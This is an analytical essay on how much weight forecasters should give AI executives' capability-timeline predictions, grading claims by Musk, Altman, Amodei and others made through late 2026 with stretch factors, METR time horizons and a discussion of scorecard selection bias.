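# How forecasters should weight AI executives' timeline claims after the misses of 2025 and 2026

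## The claims, the speakers and the question for forecasters

AI executives often predict publicly when AI will reach some level of ability, and investors, officials and forecasters have to decide how much to believe them. Several of those dates have passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The newer claim excludes whatever requires "shaping atoms", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026).

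*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats Musk's 2024 and 2026 claims as the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back two years. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, is only partly right about the wording. The 2026 claim drops physical work but predicts superhuman results on every digital task, which is arguably more than being smarter than any one person. The timing supports Marcus better. Musk put the event about 21 months away in 2024 and 16 months away in 2026. Between the two claims, at Davos in January 2026, Musk said it could come by the end of that year, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026), and by late September 2026 Musk was saying the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". In 2017 Musk had expected the milestone around 2030 to 2040. The predicted date therefore came closer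 for some years, but since 2024 it has stayed a year or two away each time Musk has given one.

### Executives and insiders

An executive claim is a public, dated statement about future AI by someone who leads an AI company or its research. Such people include Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. A forecast that a company publishes under its own name also counts, since its leaders answer for it.

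Insiders include not only executives but anyone at a frontier AI company who can see its unreleased models. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and scores AI predictions every year, lists several from insiders. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said it was "near guaranteed" that models would be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028. The same list includes confident dates for AI mathematicians and programmers from Eric Schmidt, but he stopped running Google in 2011, so he counts here as neither an executive nor an insider.

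Some cases are borderline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 looking at internal evidence at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's staff saw some of what insiders see without working at Anthropic, and their readers saw much less. The distinction is still useful because access and leadership affect a forecast differently. Access to unreleased models can make a predicted date more accurate, whereas an executive also has a company to fund and promote.

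### Three kinds of claim

Some claims are about capability on checkable tasks, where a program or an expert can mark the answer right or wrong. Julian Schrittwieser, another Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Others are about workplace use. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for some Meta projects within 12 to 18 months. The rest are about general human-level or superhuman AI. These are Musk's two statements, Altman's view that such AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, and Amodei's view that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was quite likely in two to three years.

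Claims about checkable tasks can be tested against an answer key, but workplace claims require a count, and people disagree about what to count. Readers of jessicata's list argued over whether Amodei had meant lines of code or economically useful code, and whether the claim covered the whole industry or could fairly be tested at Anthropic alone.

They also come true at different speeds. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models should handle, judging by benchmark scores, with the length that OpenAI and Google reported from real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam had to infer some of the benchmark figures from a general index of model scores, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to remain even if they are well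 off. Progress also lags on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same interview, an executive could therefore give an accurate date for checkable tasks and one that is far too early for office work.

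Speakers also mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk defined it in 2024 as AI smarter than the smartest human. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes it as machines that can do most of what a skilled human can. Hassabis has proposed a benchmark: whether a system could arrive at relativity with only the information Einstein had. One of these definitions could be met years before another, so a date for AGI means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using.

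Anthropic uses its own term, "powerful AI", for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks. In 2025 it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. This definition is fairly full but still open to dispute. One reader of jessicata's list took the definition to cover only tasks a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks. On that reading, Anthropic never promised Nobel-level discoveries, which take years.

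### The METR time horizon

For checkable tasks, many forecasters use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

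*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors wrote in a METR note (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or doubled roughly every three and a half months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast but had become harder to measure.

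A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

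The figures are also rough. According to METR's January note, the published estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

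Schrittwieser's eight-hour prediction includes a task length and a date but no success rate. The omission matters because a model that completes eight-hour tasks 98% of the time is much more useful than one that completes them half the time.

### Ignoring, discounting and correcting

A forecaster comes to each of these claims with a prior, meaning the probabilities they held before considering the claim. How far the claim should move the prior depends on how likely the speaker was to name this date if the event is near, compared with how likely they were to name it if the event is far off. If the speaker would say "a year or two" in either case, the claim should not move the prior.

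A forecaster can respond to a speaker's poor record in three ways. The first is to ignore the speaker and leave the prior unchanged. The second is to discount, giving the speaker less influence on the final forecast. The third is to correct, shifting the speaker's date to remove their usual error, and to go on learning from them.

Correcting is sometimes the best of these, because a bias does little harm to someone who knows its size and can count on it to stay the same. If a kitchen clock always runs ten minutes behind, anyone who knows this can work out the exact time from it. A clock that is right on average but varies by half an hour in either direction is worse, and its readings should be discounted. Only a stopped clock should be ignored.

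Whether a forecaster ignores, discounts or corrects an executive's claim can change the forecast by years. In an invented example, a forecaster's prior in December 2026 centers on the end of 2034, and an executive predicts the end of 2028. Ignoring the executive leaves the forecast at the end of 2034. Giving the claim a quarter of the weight in a crude average of the two dates moves it to the middle of 2033. If the forecaster knows that this executive's events reliably take twice as long as promised, the corrected claim is the end of 2030. The forecaster trusts that date more and might give it half the weight, which moves the forecast to the end of 2032. A forecaster who corrects the claim can therefore expect the event sooner than one who only discounts it, even though both accept that the executive is usually too early.

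The stretch factor is the time from a claim to the event divided by the stated horizon, which is the time from the claim to the promised date. An event that arrives on time has a factor of 1, and one that takes "twice as long" has a factor of 2. For an event that has not happened yet, a forecaster can only give a minimum. If nothing that has appeared by early December 2026 counts as AI smarter than any one human, Musk's 2024 claim has a stretch factor of at least 1.5, because 32 months have passed on a stated horizon of 21. The minimum also depends on which of his statements one scores. In the same interview, Musk said "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), and a horizon of 24 months lowers the minimum to about 1.3.

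### What "could" and "we expect" leave out

A forecast needs both a date and a probability, but executives seldom give a probability. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Amodei's statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026" and Altman's remark that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view", which has no date. Anthropic wrote "we expect", Zuckerberg's phrase was "I would guess", and OpenAI was "pretty confident" of significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond. Musk has used both "my guess" and "for sure" about much the same event. Headlines can also make a claim sound more certain, as when Morris quoted a guess under a headline that called it a prediction.

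Claims that something "could" happen are hard to score because listeners can't tell what probability the speaker meant, and the speaker can choose one afterwards. If "could" means a 10% chance, the event should fail to happen nine times in ten, so its absence barely counts against the speaker. The same absence counts for more if "could" means 60%.

When people state probabilities, forecasters can check their calibration. Things that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Claims that something "could" happen don't allow this check, however many a person makes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that does. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.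 If Cotra is well calibrated, the outcome should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles for about three in five such forecasts. By March, with a new model already measured at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. One forecast can't show whether Cotra is well calibrated, but twenty in this form would begin to.

Unlike the other executives, Legg gave a probability. In 2025 he put the chance of AGI within three years at 50%. Neither outcome would count much against a single forecast at even odds, but forecasters can use the number.

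### From months to years

Most of the claims whose deadlines have passed were short-range, because the longer-range claims made in the same years are still open. Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Current predictions range from 2027 to 2030, one to four years away.

Suppose an executive promises something in six months and it takes twelve. A forecaster could describe that miss as a delay of six months or as a stretch factor of 2. Both descriptions fit exactly, so the miss gives no reason to prefer either, but they lead to different forecasts when the same executive promises something else in three years. Under a fixed delay it takes three and a half years, and under a fixed stretch factor it takes six. If the claim is made in December 2026, the first forecast falls in the middle of 2030 and the second at the end of 2032.

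Do misses on claims about the next few months help much in judging claims about the next one to four years? Many of the short-term claims were about code and agents at work, while the long-term ones are mostly about general AI. A company may take an extra year to hand its coding over to a model because of security reviews or habit, and that delay has little bearing on when models will be able to do the work. But a person who misjudges the next six months, when the relevant models are already running at their company, may well do worse over three years.

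## How claims that fell due by December 2026 turned out

Seven of the claims in the table below came from serving AI executives and had fallen due by early December 2026. Four missed, two came true, and the seventh, Zuckerberg's, can't be graded without a count of the code in Meta's internal projects.

Small changes of wording can turn a miss into a hit, so the source of each quotation matters. Amodei's words come from the transcript of a March 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the October 2025 livestream in which Altman set his research goal. jessicata quotes Zuckerberg, Schmidt and Schrittwieser and gives the year of each remark, but not the month. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that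 grades prominent predictions, gives Altman's other claim as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", but in January 2025 Altman wrote only that we "may see" the first such agents that year.

| Speaker | Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2024 | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed | At least 1.5, or 1.3 from the later date |
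| Sam Altman, OpenAI | We "may see" the first AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed at most companies | About 1.4 at OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Models reach the ASL-3 risk level: "We may actually hit that this year" | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Met in May 2025, as a precaution | About 0.25 |
| Dario Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic got there in 2026 | About 2 to 4 at Anthropic |
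| Dario Amodei | In twelve months AI "may be" writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed | At least 1.5 at Anthropic |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI writes "most of the code" for Meta's internal coding agents in 12 to 18 months | April 2025 | April to October 2026 | No grade without Meta's own count | Unknown |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" in "the next one year" | 2025 | 2026 | Met | Under 2 |
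| Eric Schmidt | "World-class programmers" within "one or two years" | 2025 | 2026 to 2027 | Still open | None yet |
| Sam Altman | "Plausible" that OpenAI has "an intern-level AI research assistant" | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met on 6 September 2026 | About 1 |
| Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic | Models work autonomously for "full days (8 working hours)" | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met early, at 50% success | Below 1 |

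ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels, covers models that could guide an unskilled person through making a weapon that would otherwise require a doctorate. In May 2025, two months after Amodei's talk, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model met the ASL-3 threshold, so the claim only barely counts as correct.

Altman's claim about agents was roughly on time for Anthropic but late for his own company, OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits, in percent, before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By October the share was about half, so agents had joined Anthropic's workforce within the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher still made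 only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and that until June the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. June 2026 was 17 months after Altman made the claim, which had a stated horizon of 12 months. AI Forecast Ledger grades the claim as missed, which is fair for the economy as a whole.

### Ninety percent of the code

The best documented miss is Amodei's claim about code, which he made while answering a question about jobs. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

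Journalists soon changed the claim. That same week, Fortune (2025) reported it as AI writing 90% of "all the code produced", and The Information later used much the same words, though Amodei had not specified whose code he meant. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the period as six to nine months instead of the original three to six. That moves the midpoint of the range from 4.5 months to 7.5, so anyone grading the claim from that article would get a stretch factor 40% too low.

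Amodei later cleared up part of the ambiguity that jessicata's readers had been arguing over. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, he recalled predicting that AI would write 90% of the lines of code. He said this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it a "very weak criterion". He complained that many people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described several stages between the two: AI writing all the lines, then doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then doing all of them.

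Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had graded the claim as false in October 2025, a little over seven months after the talk. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he took the claim to be about Anthropic alone, which he considered the charitable reading. Drawing on public remarks and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Including single-use scripts would bring the company's figure closer to 90% than to 50%, but he thought most listeners would not count them.

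Greenblatt was bothered less by the failed prediction than by what Amodei said about it afterwards. That autumn Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. A forecaster who relies on executives to grade their own claims would have counted the prediction as correct.

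Greenblatt thought he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei for this miss. Bits compare two forecasts of the same event. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it, and two bits by giving it four times the probability. Amodei had attached no probability to this claim, so Greenblatt supplied one. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, the middle of his range, he might have put the chance of success within six months at about 65%, leaving 35% for failure. A skeptic who gave failure 80% would have given it 2.3 times the probability that Amodei did, and so would have won 1.2 bits. Even someone certain of failure would have won only 1.5 bits.

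The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising, and the company has since published or confirmed several figures. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports a company-wide range that a spokesperson gave in January 2026. In May Anthropic reported AI's share of the lines merged into production. The latest figure is in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on 26 October. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that figure and points out that the prospectus does not define "contribution".

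| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts | Months since the claim | Stretch factor if this was the 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, as Greenblatt estimated them | 7 | Not yet met (1.6 and rising) |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Not stated | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production | 14 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" | 18 | 4.0 |

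The stretch factor at Anthropic is therefore between 2 and 4, depending on when the share reached 90%. January 2026 is the earliest date that fits the company's figures, and it fits only if the top of the spokesperson's range was right. In October 2025, Greenblatt forecast that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the time of the claim, which gives factors of 2 to 3.3. These factors are based on the midpoint of Amodei's range. Using the far end, six months, lowers the factor for September 2026 from 4 to 3.

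May is a reasonable middle estimate. Anthropic describes its 80% figure as conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically rather than written by people. The true share could have been close to 90% by then. The September figure may cover more kinds of code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, but Montoro reports that, according to the prospectus, engineers contributed over 45 times the 2024 amount in the third quarter. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold within a few months, or the prospectus uses a broader measure. If the measure is broader, part of the rise from 80% to 90% comes from a change of definition.

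Employees' impressions were even further off than the official figures. According to Nolan, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, posted in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, while the spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. Cherny had not written a line by hand for over two months. People who build a coding agent use it more than their colleagues do, and can easily assume that the whole company works as their team does. Amodei may have made the same mistake in 2025, when he was thinking of teams that had reached 90%.

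Amodei's claim that AI might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months also missed its deadline. In September 2026, 18 months after the talk, Anthropic still put the share at "over 90%". The actual time is therefore at least 1.5 times his estimate, though the miss counts for less because he said "may".

If the claim was about everyone's code, it was further off. In January 2026, when Anthropic reported that AI was writing 70% to 90% of its code, the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%, according to Fortune. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. On this reading, the stretch factor had already reached 2.3 while the industry was less than halfway to 90%. If the industry has not reached 90% by December 2026, the factor is at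 least 4.6.

By one crude count, however, AI's share of code may have reached 90%. Anthropic notes that GitHub received roughly one billion commits, or saved batches of changes, in all of 2025, and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. The 2025 total is about 19 million a week. If people were still making no more than that by hand, automated tools would account for over 90% of commits by mid-2026, about 15 months after Amodei's claim. But agents save their work often, and much of it is trial code that nobody will use, so the count is weak evidence of who writes the code that companies depend on. One of jessicata's readers had objected to a global count of lines for a similar reason, since a simple script can print any number of them.

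### OpenAI's research intern

The clearest success by a serving executive is Altman's October 2025 goal for OpenAI to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September. It defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

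OpenAI's evidence is mostly about use. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's supply of computing had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main support channels, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because so few people came.

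None of these figures directly measures whether agents can do an intern's work. Researchers often run several agents at once, so the total hours grow whether or not the agents produce anything useful. The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, which is shorter than the "few days" in the company's definition.

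The main objection is that OpenAI set the goal, measured its own progress and decided whether it had succeeded. Altman spoke in October 2025 of an "intern-level AI research assistant" without giving a test for it, and the September definition doesn't set a threshold for success. OpenAI was also unlikely to announce in September that it had fallen just short, because it had made the goal the "core thrust" of its research, as Altman put it in the passage Engadget quotes. Human interns need supervision too, so interventions don't disqualify the system, but without a threshold nobody can tell how many would have.

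A competitor's results make OpenAI's achievement more believable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the improvement did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents completed a well-defined research task under human direction, as OpenAI's definition requires, five months before the deadline. OpenAI's claim should count as a hit, though it is weaker evidence than a hit that an outsider had graded against a test fixed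 in advance.

The goal also differs from a prediction because OpenAI could work toward it. Altman controlled the company's staff, computing and priorities, so meeting the goal partly reflects good planning. Amodei had much less control over how much code other companies would have AI write. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also both a plan and a forecast.

### Musk's dates and the claims still open

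Musk's April 2024 claim is the only one in the table that is about general AI. Graders agree that it missed, but jessicata calls it "mostly false" because AI's abilities are so uneven that they are hard to compare with a human's.

In 2025 Musk gave a new date, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The count excludes this claim because it doesn't fall due until 31 December 2026, but Musk has already moved his date to the end of 2027.

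When an executive restates one belief about one event with a new date, it is fairer to keep the oldest claim and let its stretch factor grow until the event happens than to count each date as a separate miss. Counting them separately would give Musk a miss for 2025, another soon for 2026, and possibly a third for his Davos remark, which was also about 2026. If AI surpasses humans at the end of 2027, his current date will be exactly right, and his 2024 claim will have a stretch factor of about 2.1.

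Several other claims will fall due within months. Anthropic's date for powerful AI is late 2026 or early 2027. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expected systems that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. Nolan reports that at Davos in January 2026 Amodei predicted AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, so that claim falls due by January 2027. In the March 2025 talk he also gave a rare probability, saying he was 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields.

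The count has to exclude open claims even when the predicted event seems to have happened. OpenAI expected in 2025 that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models would probably qualify. But a claim can come true before its deadline and can only miss after it. Counting early successes while leaving out claims that look likely to fail would overstate the executives' accuracy.

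### Which kind of claim missed most

Three of the four misses, Altman's on agents and both of Amodei's on code, are claims about workplace use. The fourth, Musk's, is about general AI and is the only claim of that kind to have fallen due.

Claims about what AI can do on checkable tasks came out much better. Schrittwieser's prediction about an eight-hour day came true early. Around March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours with a 50% success rate, and METR then put the figure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Schmidt was right about mathematics. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, and by autumn 2026 it was proving research-level theorems. He looks likely to be right about programmers too. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up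 a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run 4 times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast on average.

Fortune similarly found that Amodei was largely accurate about when capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. But the better results for capability claims may partly reflect who made them, since neither Schmidt nor Schrittwieser was running an AI company. The two hits by serving executives, on ASL-3 and the research intern, were both about capability, and in both cases the speaker's own company judged whether the claim had been met.

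Amodei gave Patel the usual explanation for workplace misses, which is slow adoption. He said a large company takes up a coding agent many months after a startup would, because it has to get legal approval, change its security permissions and roll the agent out to thousands of staff. Patel called this an excuse. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes and a business can copy one that already works. If companies still prefer to hire people, he argued, the models must lack something.

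Anthropic's figures support Patel on this miss. The company had the agent first, had every reason to use it and faced hardly any of the obstacles Amodei listed, yet it still took two to four times as long as he predicted. The models seem not to have been good enough. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, around when Claude's share approached 90%. Slow adoption does help explain why other businesses were at 20% to 40% in January 2026 while Anthropic was at 70% to 90%, since many of them could buy the same tool.

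Amodei's prediction about code missed partly because he misjudged how soon models would be able to do the job at his own company, not only because of other people's habits.

### How scorecards choose their cases

Executives look worse in public scorecards than in the table. AI Forecast Ledger's issue of 15 August 2026 listed 12 forecasts, five of which were settled. Three of those five came from AI executives (Musk's, Altman's on agents and Amodei's on code), and all three missed. The fourth miss was a 2016 prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The only forecast that came true was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

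The site sets out to grade "the loudest public predictions", which are not typical. Forecasts get repeated because they are startling, and startling forecasts about AI usually have early dates. jessicata's list has a similar bias for a different reason. It is a convenience sample that favors specific, near-term predictions because they can be graded soon, and jessicata warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Of the 11 predictions jessicata has graded, only one is simply correct. In that one, Marcus predicted that no single AI system would do more than four of a set list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Two of the 11 came from executives.

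Even if a scorecard included every prediction, most of those it could grade by now would have short dates. Suppose that in January 2025 ten executives each predict the same breakthrough, the first by the end of 2025, the second by the end of 2026 and so on through 2034, and that it arrives in mid-2029. At the end of 2026, two of the predictions have fallen due and both are wrong. Once all ten have fallen due, six turn out to be right. Anyone judging by the record at the end of 2026 would have concluded that executives' predictions are always too early, because those that allowed enough time could not yet be graded.

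Graders' personal views can also influence whose predictions they choose to score. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone planning to automate the scoring of track records asked for names. One commenter considered Marcus, but admitted that the only reasons to suggest him were that they disagreed with him and he would probably look bad. The commenter recommended choosing more or less at random among people who had made predictions about AI but were not famous for them.

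Settling the list of predictions in advance avoids much of the problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them all a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 missed. The share that came fully true was 48%, compared with 20% on AI Forecast Ledger. Its writers grade their own predictions, as OpenAI did, and choose how hard to make them, so the two rates don't show who forecasts better. But they can't leave out a prediction once it looks embarrassing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that goes further by putting the same questions to every forecaster.

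Executives also select which of their predictions to cite. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei recalled predicting in 2019 that within five years models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code. He did not mention any predictions from that time that had failed. A year later he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". A two-year delay would double the wait for something predicted to take two years.

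Collecting every dated claim in a transcript gives a fairer sample than using only the claims either side highlights. Amodei's March 2025 talk has at least four. The one about ASL-3 came true, the two about code did not, and the one about Nobel-level models remains open until 2029. AI Forecast Ledger and jessicata each graded only the claim that AI would write 90% of the code.

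## Company insiders and outside forecasters on the same milestones

A forecaster who gives executives less weight has to give more to another source, such as a survey of experts, a panel of practiced forecasters or a prior based on one of these. This helps only if the other source is more accurate. Suppose an event is 24 months away. An executive with a stretch factor (actual time divided by predicted time) of 1.5 predicts 16 months, and a panel with a stretch factor of 0.4 predicts 60. Moving all the weight from the executive to the panel increases the error from 8 months to 36.

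In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and forecasts for an expert panel, compares how well different groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He argues that the general public and superforecasters underestimated it most. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on political and economic questions. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who expected faster progress than occurred, and they were off by only a little.

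### Where the companies expected too little

Company leaders have also sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". Ten months later, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

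The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the 2028 date is harder to grade because OpenAI gave it as a date it was confident of, which is later than the date by which it gave the event even odds. If "pretty confident" meant an 80% chance by the start of 2028, and the chance was the same every month, the even-odds date would have been October 2026, which is almost exactly right. But a company that believed this would probably not have written "very small" about 2026.

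Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman had not expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon. Because this is a recollection rather than a forecast, nobody can check what he expected a year earlier, and his surprise makes the result sound more impressive. In this case, however, OpenAI's November 2025 statement supports his account.

Anthropic's revenue projections are better evidence, because journalists reported them with numbers and dates before anyone knew the outcome. According to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), the company projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion at most. Todd writes that by September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that month's pace. The projection was for a calendar year, so the figures aren't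 directly comparable. But if revenue stayed at September's level through 2027, the year's total would be nearly twice the high case and over five times the base case.

Anthropic raised its revenue projections several times, and they were still too low. In mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* thought the company would easily pass its base case of $2 billion for that year and had its optimistic case of $4 billion within reach. Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reported a projection for 2028 that was only slightly above the annual rate Anthropic reached in September 2026. Early in 2026, Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported that the company expected as much as $18 billion for that year. At September's rate, the last four months of the year alone would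 bring in nearly $22 billion.

One of these projections was for annualized revenue, so it can be compared directly. In mid-December 2025 Anthropic projected $32 billion for the end of 2026. Muppidi reported in *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year* that Anthropic had already passed $30 billion and could reach the target eight months early, which would give a stretch factor under 0.4.

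Revenue depends on prices, computing supply and customers' budgets as well as on what models can do, so it tests forecasts of capability only indirectly. But it complicates the earlier finding that executives expected workplace use too soon. Amodei expected AI to write Anthropic's code sooner than it did, but his company underestimated how much AI its customers would buy. Executives could make both errors if some customers use the models very heavily and most others are slow to start.

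Altman remembers similar caution at OpenAI. He said on a podcast in July 2026, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, that in early 2025 the company worried whether revenue would keep up with the computing it was buying. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly to have a use for the chips if sales disappointed. Altman said this now sounded absurd because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected. This is also a recollection, but it is more believable because the company committed money and staff to guarding against the shortfall he describes.

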